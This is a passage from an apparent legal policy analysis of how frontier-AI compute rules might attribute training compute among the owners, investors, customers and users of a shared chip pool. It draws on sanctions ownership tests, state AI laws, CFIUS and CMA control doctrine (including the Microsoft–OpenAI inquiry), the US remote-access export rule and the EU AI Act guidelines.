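Aggregation would need to change before a compute rule could use it. BIS and OFAC add stakes together because every owner in the sum is already on a list, and they need only decide whether the company should face the same restrictions. A compute rule has to attribute the pool to a particular developer, and adding A's 20% to B's 50% shows only that developers own most of the example pool. The British approach may fit better. In its *UK Financial Sanctions FAQs*, the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation says it does not add together the holdings of separate sanctioned persons unless, for example, they have a joint arrangement.

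### Half of a half

OFAC starts with the blocked persons and adds every company in which they together own at least half. It treats each added company as blocked, counts everything that company owns in full at the next link, and repeats the process until no further company qualifies. Like the voting rules in merger and banking law, this method does not multiply percentages along a chain of companies. If a blocked person owns 50% of Company X, and X owns 50% of Company Y, then Y is blocked. BIS applied the same reasoning in its notice to a company that is half owned by two listed parties and owns half of another company.

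Multiplying the two 50% stakes gives the person's share of Y's profits, which is 25%. A third 50% link would reduce that share to 12.5%, but the company at the end of the chain would still be blocked.

The link-by-link method can also produce the lower figure. In an example from the law firm Davis Polk, the listed party owns 49% of X and 40% of Y, and X owns another 60% of Y. Multiplying along each chain and adding the results gives

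0.49 × 0.60 + 0.40 = 0.694,

or about 69%. Yet OFAC does not treat Y as blocked. X is below 50%, so its stake in Y drops out and only the direct 40% remains. Davis Polk expects BIS to apply its rule in the same way.

| Stake in X | X's stake in Y | Direct stake in Y | Share of Y, link by link | Share of Y, multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| 49% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 69.4% |
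| 50% | 60% | 40% | 100% | 70% |

The party's stake in X differs by one percentage point between the last two rows. That point adds 0.6 percentage points to the party's share of Y under multiplication and 60 under OFAC's method.

Each method suits a different purpose. Sanctions officials worry that a blocked person will use a company it half owns to reach another company, even if its share of the profits shrinks along the way. An economic test for compute rests on motive, and a party with a quarter of the profits has roughly a quarter of the owners' combined motive, which multiplying ownership percentages along the chain measures directly. Tax law uses the same multiplication to identify common owners. It treats shares held by a corporation as belonging to anyone who owns 5% or more of the corporation's value, in proportion to that ownership.

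### The example pool by economic interest

B has exactly 50%, so the choice between "50% or more" and "more than 50%" decides whether the pool company has any controller. Sanctions authorities disagree about which threshold to use. Akin Gump's *EU Publishes New Best Practices Guidance* (2024) reports that the Council of the European Union moved from "more than 50%" to "50% or more" on 3 July 2024, matching the United States. Britain kept "more than 50%", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A party in B's position could therefore count as owning a company under American and EU sanctions but not under British ones, and it could fall below the American and EU thresholds by selling a single share.

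| Party | Economic interest | More than 50% | 50% or more | 25% or more | Compute in proportion to interest (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 20% | No | No | No | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| Developer B | 50% | No | Yes | Yes | 1.56 × 10^26 |
| Developer C | 0% | No | No | No | 0 |
| Fund D | 30% | No | No | Yes | 9.3 × 10^25 |

At a 25% threshold, B and D pass but A fails, although A has the most votes. If the rule attributed the whole pool to each party that passed, B's total would be 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, ten times what it used for its own training run.

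The last column shows a less strict method that divides the pool in proportion to economic interest. The shares add up to 100%, so a regulator that summed every party's total would count the pool once. B would still exceed 10^26 FLOP, and A and D would not. But C's total would be zero, as under a voting test.

A 25% "vote or value" rule would cover A, B and D, but a rule that required 25% of both would cover only D, the one shareholder that trained no model.

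These results all depend on the drafter separating value from votes. OFAC's guidance refers to "a 50 percent or greater interest" without distinguishing the two, which causes little trouble when each share carries equal rights. In the example pool company, however, A's percentage of the votes is more than twice its percentage of the economic interest. If the test left "ownership" undefined, lawyers would have to argue over which figure counts.

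### Passive investors and lenders

Low voting thresholds already treat passive investors such as Fund D as controllers, and economic tests include more of them. A pension fund with a large non-voting stake would count as a controller, and so would a bank if the test included debt. Such investors might respond by keeping their stakes small or demanding higher returns, which would raise the cost of building pools without making any model safer.

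This objection carries little weight in sanctions law, because one purpose of sanctions is to deny blocked persons the use of their property. A blocked person who collects dividends but never attends a meeting still benefits from that property. A compute rule has no such purpose. Nobody is harmed when a pension fund profits from renting out chips, and the profit does not show that the fund chose what ran on them.

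The objection also weakens the argument from motive. Someone who earns money from a pool has a motive to steer the business so that its chips stay busy and its customers pay, but an investor may not care whether a customer trains a frontier model or predicts the weather. An owner that is also a developer has more at stake, because it may want to favour its own training runs or delay a rival's. Economic interest is therefore better evidence about B than about D, even where their percentages are similar.

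A drafter could account for that difference by counting economic interests only when a developer or one of its affiliates holds them. In the example, this removes D and leaves B as the only controller at 25%. But a developer could then avoid the test by having a friendly fund hold the stake and pass the profits on by contract. To prevent this, the rule would have to treat whoever finally receives the profits as the holder of the interest.

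Ordinary loans are easier to exclude. A bank that receives fixed interest earns no more when the pool company does well, and its claim on the chips matters only if the borrower fails to pay. An exemption could cover loans at a fixed or market rate but not loans whose return rises with the pool company's profits, since those are closer to shares. The exemption would also have to end on default, because a lender that takes over the chips can decide who uses them next. If it leases them to a single developer, it may have more say over the next training run than any of the former shareholders had.

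## Tests that ask who has influence in fact

Developer C uses 60% of the example pool, but neither a voting test nor an economic test counts it as a controller. An influence test might, because it has a regulator examine the whole relationship between two parties and judge whether one can shape what the other does. That power can come from shares, a contract, a loan or anything else. Lawyers call this kind of rule an open standard because no fixed number decides the result.

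The main reason to prefer an open standard is that companies can swap one source of power for another. A cloud company might give up its seat on a developer's board but keep the right to approve the developer's contracts with rival clouds. A regulator that counted directors would conclude that the cloud company's control had ended, though the developer would still need its permission to sign those contracts. A 15% stake, a large loan and an exclusive supply contract might also be strong enough together to change a developer's plans, even if each is too weak alone. A legislature would struggle to write a threshold for that combination, because votes, debt and chip time have no common unit.

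### "Affiliate" in the state AI laws

California's SB 53 contains an open standard of control, perhaps by accident. In the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, an affiliate is "a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person", directly or through intermediaries. The definitions section defines twelve terms, but not "control" or "person". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary of the bill doesn't mention a test of control in the other provisions either.

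The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates companies whose shares trade on American exchanges. Its *§ 240.12b–2 Definitions* (2024) describes an affiliate in almost the same words as the sentence above, but also defines control, as "the power to direct or cause the direction of the management and policies" of a person, whether through voting shares, "by contract, or otherwise". Under that wording, a supply contract or a loan could make one company another's affiliate. A 10% stake neither establishes control nor rules it out. Mondaq's *Affiliate status under SEC and Nasdaq rules* lists the facts that commonly support a finding of control, including board roles, coordinated voting, vetoes, and leverage as a creditor or trading partner.

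A broad reading of control can lighten a company's duties under an SEC reporting rule, whereas under SB 53 it can only add to them, because each additional affiliate adds revenue. The SEC wrote its definition for company reports and uses it partly to sort companies by the market value of the shares that non-affiliates hold. Suppose a company's shares are worth $800 million and one investor owns 15% of them. The company is above the $700 million line for the largest filers, whose status affects their reporting deadlines, unless the investor is an affiliate. In that case, the investor's $120 million is excluded and the company falls below the line, at $680 million.

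A California court might still borrow the SEC's meaning, since the two sentences are so alike. But American arms-export rules use the same sentence with a different definition of control. CustomsMobile's *§ 120.66* defines it as the authority or ability to set a firm's general policies or direct its daily operations. The rule presumes that a holder of 25% or more of the votes has control, unless someone else holds as much or more. In the example pool, it would presume that Developer A has control, but not Fund D, which the banking statute also covers. SB 53's definitions don't specify which of these meanings applies.

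New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, both due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also leave control undefined. The New York State Senate's *§ 1420. Definitions* (2026) uses California's wording for "affiliate", as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, enacted in July 2026. The omission matters more in New York than it once did because legislators replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's group revenue test, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

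New York defines "person" to include any "group of persons acting in concert". The engrossed version of the Illinois bill, which predates final passage, uses the same phrase. Under this wording, developers who train a model together might count as one person, and therefore as one frontier developer, even if none controls another.

### Contracts and vetoes in foreign investment review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign investments in American businesses for national security risks. Its definition of control is much more detailed than any in the state AI laws. The eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control* defines control as the power to decide important matters affecting a business, whether or not the holder uses it. Control can come from a majority or a "dominant minority" of the votes, from board seats, proxies or contracts, or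 from an informal arrangement with other investors. The matters include selling the main assets, closing or moving research facilities, approving the budget, entering or ending significant contracts, appointing senior managers, and setting policy on confidential technical information.

The regulation also gives worked examples, six of which appear below.

| Foreign investors' stake | Other facts | Control? |
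|---|---|---|
| 7% | Can terminate the company's significant contracts | Yes |
| 9% | Can veto important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
| 13% | Names one of seven directors and has only listed minority protections | No |
| 20% | Has irrevocably agreed to stay passive and has two listed protections | No |
| Five investors with 10% each | Financed the purchase jointly and vote as a block | Yes |
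| Five investors with 10% each | Have no arrangement, formal or informal | No |

The listed protections do not amount to control by themselves. They include the power to block a sale of all the company's assets and the right to buy enough new shares to avoid dilution.

The investor with 7% has control and the one with 20% does not, so no shareholding threshold could classify both correctly. This clearly illustrates the case for open standards.

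The definition suits its original purpose because national security officials need to know what a hostile owner could do. A power therefore counts even if nobody has used it, and a veto may be enough. The definition is also less harsh than it looks, because a finding of control only allows a review, in which officials can still decide that the investment is harmless. SB 53 has no such review, and its heavier duties follow automatically from the revenue total.

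A compute rule would also need its own list of important matters. The list should include ending significant contracts, since the pool company's largest contracts determine who gets the chips. It should also include choosing which job runs first, which CFIUS does not list.

### The British scale

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers, recognises three levels of control, set out in its *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). The highest is a controlling interest, which gives full legal control. Below it is de facto control, the ability to determine another company's policy without a controlling interest. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect that policy materially without determining it. "Policy" means a company's strategy and market behaviour. The CMA can review a deal that gives an acquirer any of these levels, or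 moves it from a lower level to a higher one, if the companies meet a turnover or market share test.

CFIUS and the CMA treat vetoes differently. The CMA cites the right to veto another company's proposals as an example of influence, but requires the ability to decide policy for de facto control. An investor that can veto the dismissal of senior executives could therefore have control in an American foreign investment review but only material influence in a British merger review. A drafter who borrows the word "control" from either system should say whether the power to block a decision counts as control.

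The CMA accepts that there is no "bright line" between material influence and de facto control. It looks at votes, board seats, supply relationships and loans, and in AI cases, compute commitments and distribution agreements. For each, it considers whether one company has become so dependent that the other can influence or control its commercial policy.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA opened its investigation in December 2023, after the board of OpenAI's parent nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days with Microsoft's support. Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. Too much time had passed for the CMA to review how Microsoft acquired that influence, so it had to decide whether the influence had since increased to de facto control.

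Microsoft's formal rights over OpenAI were modest. It had invested over $13 billion, but it could not appoint a director, and its vetoes were generally ordinary investor protections. From December 2023 to July 2024 it could send a non-voting observer to the nonprofit's board. The companies' internal documents showed more influence than these rights suggest. Microsoft dealt regularly with OpenAI's senior managers, and the CMA found instances where Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder to considerably influence OpenAI's commercial policy.

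Altman's return to OpenAI was weaker evidence of Microsoft's control than it first seemed. OpenAI's board gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice before announcing his dismissal. Microsoft then hired Altman temporarily and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, and without that support he might not have been reinstated. But a large majority of the staff had threatened to resign, and Microsoft's views on the new board were not decisive. The CMA called Microsoft an influential actor rather than a driver of events.

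Compute gave Microsoft another way to put pressure on OpenAI. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive compute supplier for years, while OpenAI's demand for chips grew rapidly. The CMA found that this position could affect OpenAI's incentive to act independently, and that Microsoft's conduct had limited OpenAI's ability to work with some companies that used other clouds.

Microsoft also held an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property, although OpenAI kept identical rights for itself. In 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with a software company that competed with one of Microsoft's products. That collaboration did not go ahead, but a deal to put ChatGPT features into Apple devices did.

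The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but not de facto control. OpenAI's new investors and suppliers were important to its reasoning. In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank, Nvidia and Microsoft, and arranged a $4.4 billion credit facility with a group of banks. In January 2025, Microsoft replaced its exclusivity over most new capacity with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it the business before going elsewhere. Microsoft also let OpenAI build capacity with other companies, primarily for research and training, which made the Stargate project with SoftBank, Oracle and the investor MGX possible. The CMA gave particular weight to these compute changes, even though Microsoft remained the exclusive supplier for OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies' software uses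 its models.

The decision describes the position in March 2025 and does not settle whether Microsoft had de facto control in 2023, when OpenAI had fewer alternatives. Under a compute rule with the same test, a supplier could control a developer when a training run starts and lose control before it ends because the developer signed a contract with another supplier. The rule would have to set a date for judging control, as it would for options and hypothetical dissolutions.

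The CMA was also judging influence over commercial policy, which is not quite the right test for a compute rule. Throughout the partnership, OpenAI decided which models to develop and what research to pursue, so Microsoft's influence over OpenAI's sales and partnerships is weak evidence that Microsoft was responsible for any particular training run.

Affiliate status would not change OpenAI's result under SB 53's revenue test. The CMA puts OpenAI's 2024 revenue at about $3.5 billion, well above $500 million even without Microsoft's $245 billion. The definition of "control" matters for a young laboratory with little revenue and a similar agreement, because it could decide whether the laboratory is a large frontier developer. If "control" has the SEC's meaning, a backer with material influence but not de facto control would probably not be an affiliate, because influencing a company's policies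 falls short of directing them. If a court read "control" as broadly as CFIUS does, the laboratory's promise to buy computing from only one supplier might be enough to establish control, since it restricts the significant contracts the laboratory can sign.

### Influence that builds up in pieces

Vaithyanathan (2026) argues in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* that merger authorities look for the wrong thing, a single acquisition of lasting power over another company's decisions. In frontier AI, she writes, power accumulates through partial stakes, compute agreements and access close to the board, and no single step reaches the legal threshold. Since late 2023, authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed eight deals between leading AI laboratories and large technology companies and found nearly all of them to be outside merger law.

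Her main example is the Microsoft decision. OpenAI's new suppliers were good for competition and also helped keep the partnership outside the CMA's jurisdiction. Later in 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal and disclosed a stake of about 27%. In her view, OpenAI's dependence had changed form but not ended. She adds that a compute supplier can learn about a laboratory's technical plans from ordinary billing, and that early infrastructure choices become hard to reverse before any authority examines them.

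Her description of the pattern is persuasive, but the British case supports a narrower criticism, mostly about timing. The CMA's lowest level of control, material influence, was broad enough to cover Microsoft's position from 2019. The CMA did not investigate then because the sector was young and OpenAI sold nothing in Britain, and by 2023 it was too late to review the 2019 change. Merger authorities usually examine a change in control once, whereas a compute rule could require developers to reassess their position every year or before every large run. That would catch gradual gains in influence without broadening the definition.

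Vaithyanathan concedes that a standard broad enough to catch dispersed influence would also catch ordinary investment, and that regulators would need new kinds of evidence to separate the two. In the example pool, a regulator could plausibly find that all four parties have material influence through votes, investment or purchases. If the rule assigned the whole pool to each of them, their totals would add up to about 1.24 × 10^27 FLOP, four times the computation the chips performed. Dividing the pool into shares would also be difficult, because the CMA's phrase "high degree" does not correspond to a percentage.

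De facto control is a safer threshold for that reason, though possibly no developer would meet it. On the facts given, none of the four can determine the pool company's policy alone.

### Knowing one's status before training

The most serious objection to influence tests is that a developer may not be able to work out its status before it starts training. The FTC dropped working control from the premerger rules in 1978 because of this problem. More recently, Microsoft and OpenAI gave different answers about Microsoft's influence over OpenAI, even though both had access to the contracts and dealt with the same regulator, the CMA. Microsoft acknowledged that it had material influence, but OpenAI initially told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control.

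The law firm Macfarlanes, in *Open and shut lessons from the CMA's Microsoft OpenAI merger inquiry*, questions why an investigation that was mainly about jurisdiction took 15 months. It took that long partly because the CMA reviewed large volumes of internal documents while the partnership was still changing. The investigation ran for 453 days, from 8 December 2023 to 5 March 2025, long enough for five consecutive 90-day training runs. A statutory deadline would help only if it started running early in the investigation. The CMA formally launched this inquiry on 4 March 2025, one day before it announced its decision, according to the timetable in *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023).

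Defenders of open standards can point out that regulators make them predictable with examples and presumptions. CFIUS publishes worked examples and a list of harmless minority protections. The arms-export rule sets a presumption of control at 25%. BIS, the agency behind the Affiliates Rule, has another rule that uses rebuttable presumptions to identify foreign companies that American companies control in fact. If an American and a foreign company participate equally in a joint venture and the American one can appoint the chief operating officer, BIS presumes that the American company controls it. Without that right, BIS presumes control only if other facts support the presumption. BIS also presumes control in fact where three American companies each hold 20% of the votes and regularly vote together.

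Earlier decisions should also make later ones easier to predict. The CMA, for example, took its list of AI-specific factors from its previous decision on Microsoft's partnership with Mistral AI, a French developer. But the CMA removed confidential passages from the published OpenAI decision, including many of the details of how Microsoft could use compute as leverage. A developer therefore can't fully compare its own supply contract with Microsoft's on the points that matter most.

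California may have no one with the authority to issue guidance of this kind. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators removed a provision from SB 53 that would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the bill covers. The Department of Technology can only recommend changes to other definitions. Until the Legislature or a court explains "control", developers will have to rely on their lawyers' reading of it.

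A legislature could also remove the risk of unfair penalties by starting the duties only after a regulator has made a finding, as American banking law does for "controlling influence". But this would delay the duties, and a developer might finish its training run before they begin.

My preference, if one has to choose, would be presumptions for common cases and a finding for the rest.

### What a regulator would need to know about Developer C

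The facts in the example do not even show whether C influences the pool company or the pool company influences C. Microsoft gained influence over OpenAI partly by being its supplier, so the pool company might have influence over C. But a customer that takes 60% of a supplier's capacity might instead have influence over the supplier. The regulator would need at least five kinds of facts.

| Subject | Suggests that C influences the pool company | Suggests that the pool company influences C |
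|---|---|---|
| Replacement | The pool company has no other customer for C's capacity | C has no other supplier that could take over its run |
| Duration | C can leave at short notice | The pool company can end or reduce C's access at short notice |
| Consent rights | C can block new customers, chip sales or expansion | The pool company can block C's contracts with other suppliers |
| Money | C has lent to the pool company or guaranteed its debts | C owes the pool company large sums |
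| Past conduct | Managers changed their plans after C objected | C dropped a project after the pool company objected |

C and the pool company may depend on each other. If C cannot move its training run and the company cannot replace C's payments, neither may be able to dictate terms to the other.

Existing disclosure duties would supply little of this. The New York State Senate's *§ 1428. Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a privately held large frontier developer to name everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it. The threshold is 50% if the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded. The statute does not specifically require disclosure of supply contracts, licences or loans, but the state office that receives the statements can require further information, which could include C's capacity contract and any loan agreement or guarantee. But contracts alone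 might not be enough. In the Microsoft case, the CMA relied on internal documents to find out how the companies used their consent rights in practice.

C's total depends heavily on the answers, as two versions of its contract show. Suppose first that C rents its chips at the market price, can leave on 30 days' notice, and has no say over other customers, and that the pool company has a waiting list. C then has little influence over the company, so its total would be zero under a rule based only on influence, even though C ran the largest training job in the pool. Now suppose C has paid for five years in advance, and the pool company needs C's consent to sell chips or sign another large customer. Under CFIUS's wording, C would probably control the company. If control meant counting the whole pool's compute, C's total would be 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, including A's and B's training runs, which C may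 know nothing about.

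## Tests that ask who directs the computing

A direction test attributes each training run to the party that decides what to train. Developer C decided on the largest run in the example pool, so its 1.87 × 10^26 FLOP count as C's, regardless of the terms in C's contract on selling chips or approving new customers. A and B are each attributed the runs they chose, and chip ownership doesn't affect the result.

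These tests focus on whoever planned the training run because that party chose the model's size, data and training method, which give a frontier model dangerous abilities such as helping someone attack a computer network. That party is usually also the only one able to carry out the legal duties. Fund D could write a safety framework for C's model if a statute required one, but it has never seen the model and cannot test or change it.

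Assigning computing by who directs it also counts each operation once, so the parties' totals add up to what the chips did. A low voting threshold or a broad influence test can assign the whole pool to several parties. Totals by direction also stay the same when the owners reorganise. If B exchanged its shares for non-voting ones, the same party would still direct each run.

The test is less useful when nobody has decided how the computing will be used. An owner that rents out all its chips has a total of zero under the test, although it may be able to use them itself once the contracts end. Lawmakers who worry about that future capacity will still want to know who holds voting power over the owner.

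### The decisions behind a run

In guidance for a licensing scheme it has since abolished, BIS, the agency behind the Affiliates Rule, recognised that different companies may own a data centre's building, own its chips, guard the site, secure the systems and have access to the compute. It told the owner of the chips to apply. A direction test would start with the party that has access, but several separate decisions must still be made between having access and producing a model.

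The first step is to allocate the capacity, which in a shared pool usually happens by contract, months before any training. An allocation limits how large a run can be but not what it computes, since the same 60,000 chips can train a language model or forecast the weather.

Scheduling determines which job starts first and which one waits when chips fail. The operator's software often does this automatically, following priorities in the contracts. A developer's priority can matter more than its share of the chips. If A's jobs could displace C's, A might finish on time with 30% of the chips while C, with 60%, fell a month behind.

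The choice of workload is the decision most closely tied to the risk. It covers what model to train, on which data, by what method, and when to stop. The pool company may know only how many chips are in use.

Whoever holds the weights after a training run can release the model, train it further or delete it. Possession of the weights also helps identify the developer when one company does technical work for another. Suppose company C hires a contractor, which picks the technical settings and delivers the weights only to C. The run is C's because C chose the model and kept the weights. If the contractor may keep a copy and use it, the contractor has a claim to be a second developer.

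Different parties often make these decisions, so a drafter has to rank them. Choice of workload should come first and possession of the weights second. Allocation and scheduling are better treated as evidence, because a party can make both decisions without knowing or caring what the chips compute. The last decision, ending a customer's access, raises harder questions, covered below with the cloud companies.

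### The American remote access rule

In November 2026, the United States adopted an export control aimed at companies from listed countries. Whether it applies depends on who uses the chips in someone else's data centre. The rule does not regulate developers that share a pool or determine which of them is responsible for a model, but it is the most detailed recent attempt to write "use of compute" into law.

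Companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in countries such as Malaysia. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this position to a 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS had reasoned that a company supplying computing capacity ships nothing to the user. In its press release on the new rule, BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries.

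#### The threshold

The central provision, § 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows they are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" (total processing performance). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group.

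An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The threshold then comes to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96,

and 758 chips exceed it, the figure given in the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). With the newer B200 chip, 334 are enough.

If the chips in the example pool reach their stated speed on 16-bit numbers, each has a TPP of 16,000 and the whole pool has 1.6 billion, about 133 times the threshold. A customer would exceed the threshold with 751 chips. At 40% utilisation, those chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The threshold is therefore far too low to identify frontier developers, though it may suit a policy of keeping computing power from an adversary.

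The threshold also measures computing speed, with no minimum period. As written, it would be exceeded by access to 1,000 H100s for one day but not by access to 700 for a year, although the second customer could do about 255 times as much computing. A rule about training compute would have to count total operations.

#### Access "to or for" a company

The provision covers access "to or for" a company, including access through an intermediary. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the preamble extends this to a data centre whose customer is from an unlisted country but trains models for a company from a listed country, helps train them, or merely provides that company with models.

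A compute rule could borrow the first of these. If C rented the chips and trained a model that another developer had ordered and would keep, the word "for" would correctly attribute the run to that other developer. The recipient of a finished model gains a capability, which export controls are meant to prevent, but it may have had no part in the decision to train. A compute rule that copied the whole phrase, including the part about providing a model, could therefore attribute C's run to C's customers.

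#### Headquarters and ultimate parent

A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries, including China, Russia and Iran. A Chinese developer's subsidiary in Singapore is therefore covered wherever it rents computing. BIS had used the same approach for chip sales since November 2023. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance confirming that the older requirement still applied to foreign subsidiaries.

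Nationality would be irrelevant to most compute rules, but tracing a developer to its ultimate parent would be useful. If one parent owns two laboratories and sets the research plans of both, their runs should probably count together. Finding the parent requires a test of control, however, so even a rule based on use must give some consideration to votes or influence. The export rule also combines use with control. Its trigger refers to headquarters and parents, but BIS also expects a data centre's customer checks to look for direct or indirect "ownership or control" by persons in the listed countries.

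#### Who has to act

Although the threshold depends on what customers can use, the licensing duty falls on the companies that supply or hold the chips. A supplier must collect information about how the data centre screens its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of the forbidden use until the supplier resolves the doubt.

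An operator can need a new licence even if its chips never move. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a transfer. An operator therefore needs authorisation to let a covered customer expand beyond the threshold. Data centres already serving covered companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get authorisation. Computing for shopping and social media recommendations is exempt if the exporter reports it.

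This arrangement is practical for BIS, which can reach the holders of American chips more easily than it can reach their foreign customers. Under a compute rule, the regulator would have better access to the developer and could place the main duties on it, with the operator keeping records. The export rule covers only foreign data centres, so it wouldn't apply to a pool inside the United States.

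#### More than half of the use

BIS also announced a new interpretation of the 2023 restriction, which applies to chips exported for a company headquartered in a listed country. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the restriction now covers chips for a data centre where such a company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, using more than 50% of the total compute. This is a fixed threshold based on use, and C's 60% would exceed it.

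The main user's identity gives BIS good evidence of whether a shipment of chips was really meant for a forbidden customer, but attributing compute is a different question. If a compute rule attributed all of the pool's compute to the main user, C's total would be 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, including two runs that C didn't choose. If C's share fell to half, the pool would have no main user and C's total would drop to zero. Attributing to C only the runs it directs avoids both results.

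BIS maintains that the restriction has always had this meaning, a claim that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls "contestable". WilmerHale doubts whether BIS has authority for every part of the new rule, because BIS had supported a bill to let it control remote access, and that bill has not become law. The doubt arises because BIS is applying an export statute to a service. A legislature that wrote its own compute rule would not have this problem, but the doubt makes the November rule a less settled model to copy. The rule is also interim, and BIS is taking comments on it until 19 January 2027.

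### Several buildings, one pool

A pool can occupy several sites, so any rule that measures capacity must specify which sites to count together. President Biden's 2023 executive order used a narrow interim definition of the computing clusters that had to be reported. A cluster was a set of machines in a single data centre, connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

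The example pool's 100,000 chips have a combined peak of exactly 10^20 FLOP/s. They would have reached the threshold in the order, which is no longer in force, if they were in one building with fast connections. If they were split equally between two buildings, each half would have fallen short, even if one training run used both. This difference depends on the word "single" in the order. The reporting duty fell on whoever acquired, developed or possessed a cluster, which fits the pool company better than C.

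The 2026 export rule counts access at one data centre or across "linked data centers". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer summarise these as facilities whose physical or digital connections let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. The two halves of the example pool would probably qualify if the operator could move jobs between them. Less integrated sites are harder to classify. Because "and" joins the three activities, an operator might argue that two buildings which split one training run but never replicate data are not linked.

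The rule also leaves open whether to add up the access of separate covered customers. If two unrelated Chinese developers each rent 400 H100s in one data centre, each has access to about 6.3 million TPP, but together they have about 12.7 million and exceed the threshold. Adding their access together makes sense for limiting how much American computing power reaches China, but not for finding out who is responsible for a training run, because neither developer directs the other's run.

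Counting operations separately for each training run avoids most of these problems. If C's run uses 30,000 chips in each of two cities, the operations in both count toward the same total because they train the same weights, however the buildings are connected. A definition of linked sites is needed only for duties that depend on capacity, such as registering a pool before anyone trains on it.

### Developing a model and having one developed

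The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models address joint development more directly than the export rule does. They cover several arrangements and specify who counts as the provider in each, and therefore who carries the AI Act's duties. A company that has another company develop a model for it and then places that model on the market is the provider. If a company develops a model and uploads it to someone else's repository, the developer is the provider, not the repository's owner.

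In both cases, the Commission treats the party for which the work was done as the provider, regardless of who supplied the labour or equipment. C would be the provider of a model it ordered from a contractor, and the pool company would not become a provider merely by running the chips.

Treating a consortium's coordinator as the usual provider gives regulators a contact. But a coordinator may only organise meetings and file paperwork while the members choose the data and divide the chips. If the members have equal say, naming the coordinator is only administratively convenient, and the coordinator could be the party with the least influence over the run.

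As a rough indication, the guidelines also count a company that modifies another's model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Suppose A releases the weights of its model, which took 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. B would become a provider of the modified model after using more than 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it, about the size of B's own run in the example. The company that decided to make the changes is then responsible for them, as it would be under a direction test.

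The European definition requires, in part, that a developer place its model on the market. This requirement fits a compute rule badly because placement happens after training, and may never happen if the developer uses the model only inside its own company. A rule whose duties begin before or during a training run needs a definition that doesn't depend on release.

### The example pool by use

The three developers ran at the same utilisation, so each one's share of the capacity is also its share of the operations.

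| Party | Capacity used | Compute directed (FLOP) | Above 10^26? | More than half of the use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 30% | 9.3 × 10^25 | No | No |
| Developer B | 10% | 3.1 × 10^25 | No | No |
| Developer C | 60% | 1.87 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Fund D | 0% | 0 | No | No |

Under a test that asks who directs the computing, C is the only party above the threshold. C's share of the pool is zero under both voting and economic tests, and could be anywhere from zero to the whole pool under an influence test. The direction test's result also agrees with SB 53, which is a strong point in its favour.

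C's lead depends on C using the chips itself. If C passed a third of its capacity to another developer that chose its own workload, C would keep 1.24 × 10^26 FLOP and the newcomer would have 6.2 × 10^25. C's contract with the pool company would still show C at 60%. A regulator therefore has to examine the jobs as well as the first contract, and some customers will have reasons to hide their jobs.

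### Cloud companies and the power to cut off supply

A cloud company may serve many rival developers from one pool. Suppose ten customers each use 5 × 10^25 FLOP for training in a year. A rule based on who owns the chips would attribute all 5 × 10^26 FLOP to the company and make it a large frontier developer, even though none of the ten models is above the threshold and the company chose none of them. A test based on who directs the training would attribute none of this computing to the company. If the company also had a laboratory that trained its own models, only those runs would count toward its total.

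Yet the cloud company can stop a training run by ending the customer's access to chips. Whether this power counts as direction depends on what the company can get the customer to do by threatening to use it. Most contracts let the company stop service if the customer doesn't pay or breaks the law. That right doesn't let the company choose the model or its data. Nearly every cloud company has it, so treating it as direction would attribute most rented compute to cloud companies.

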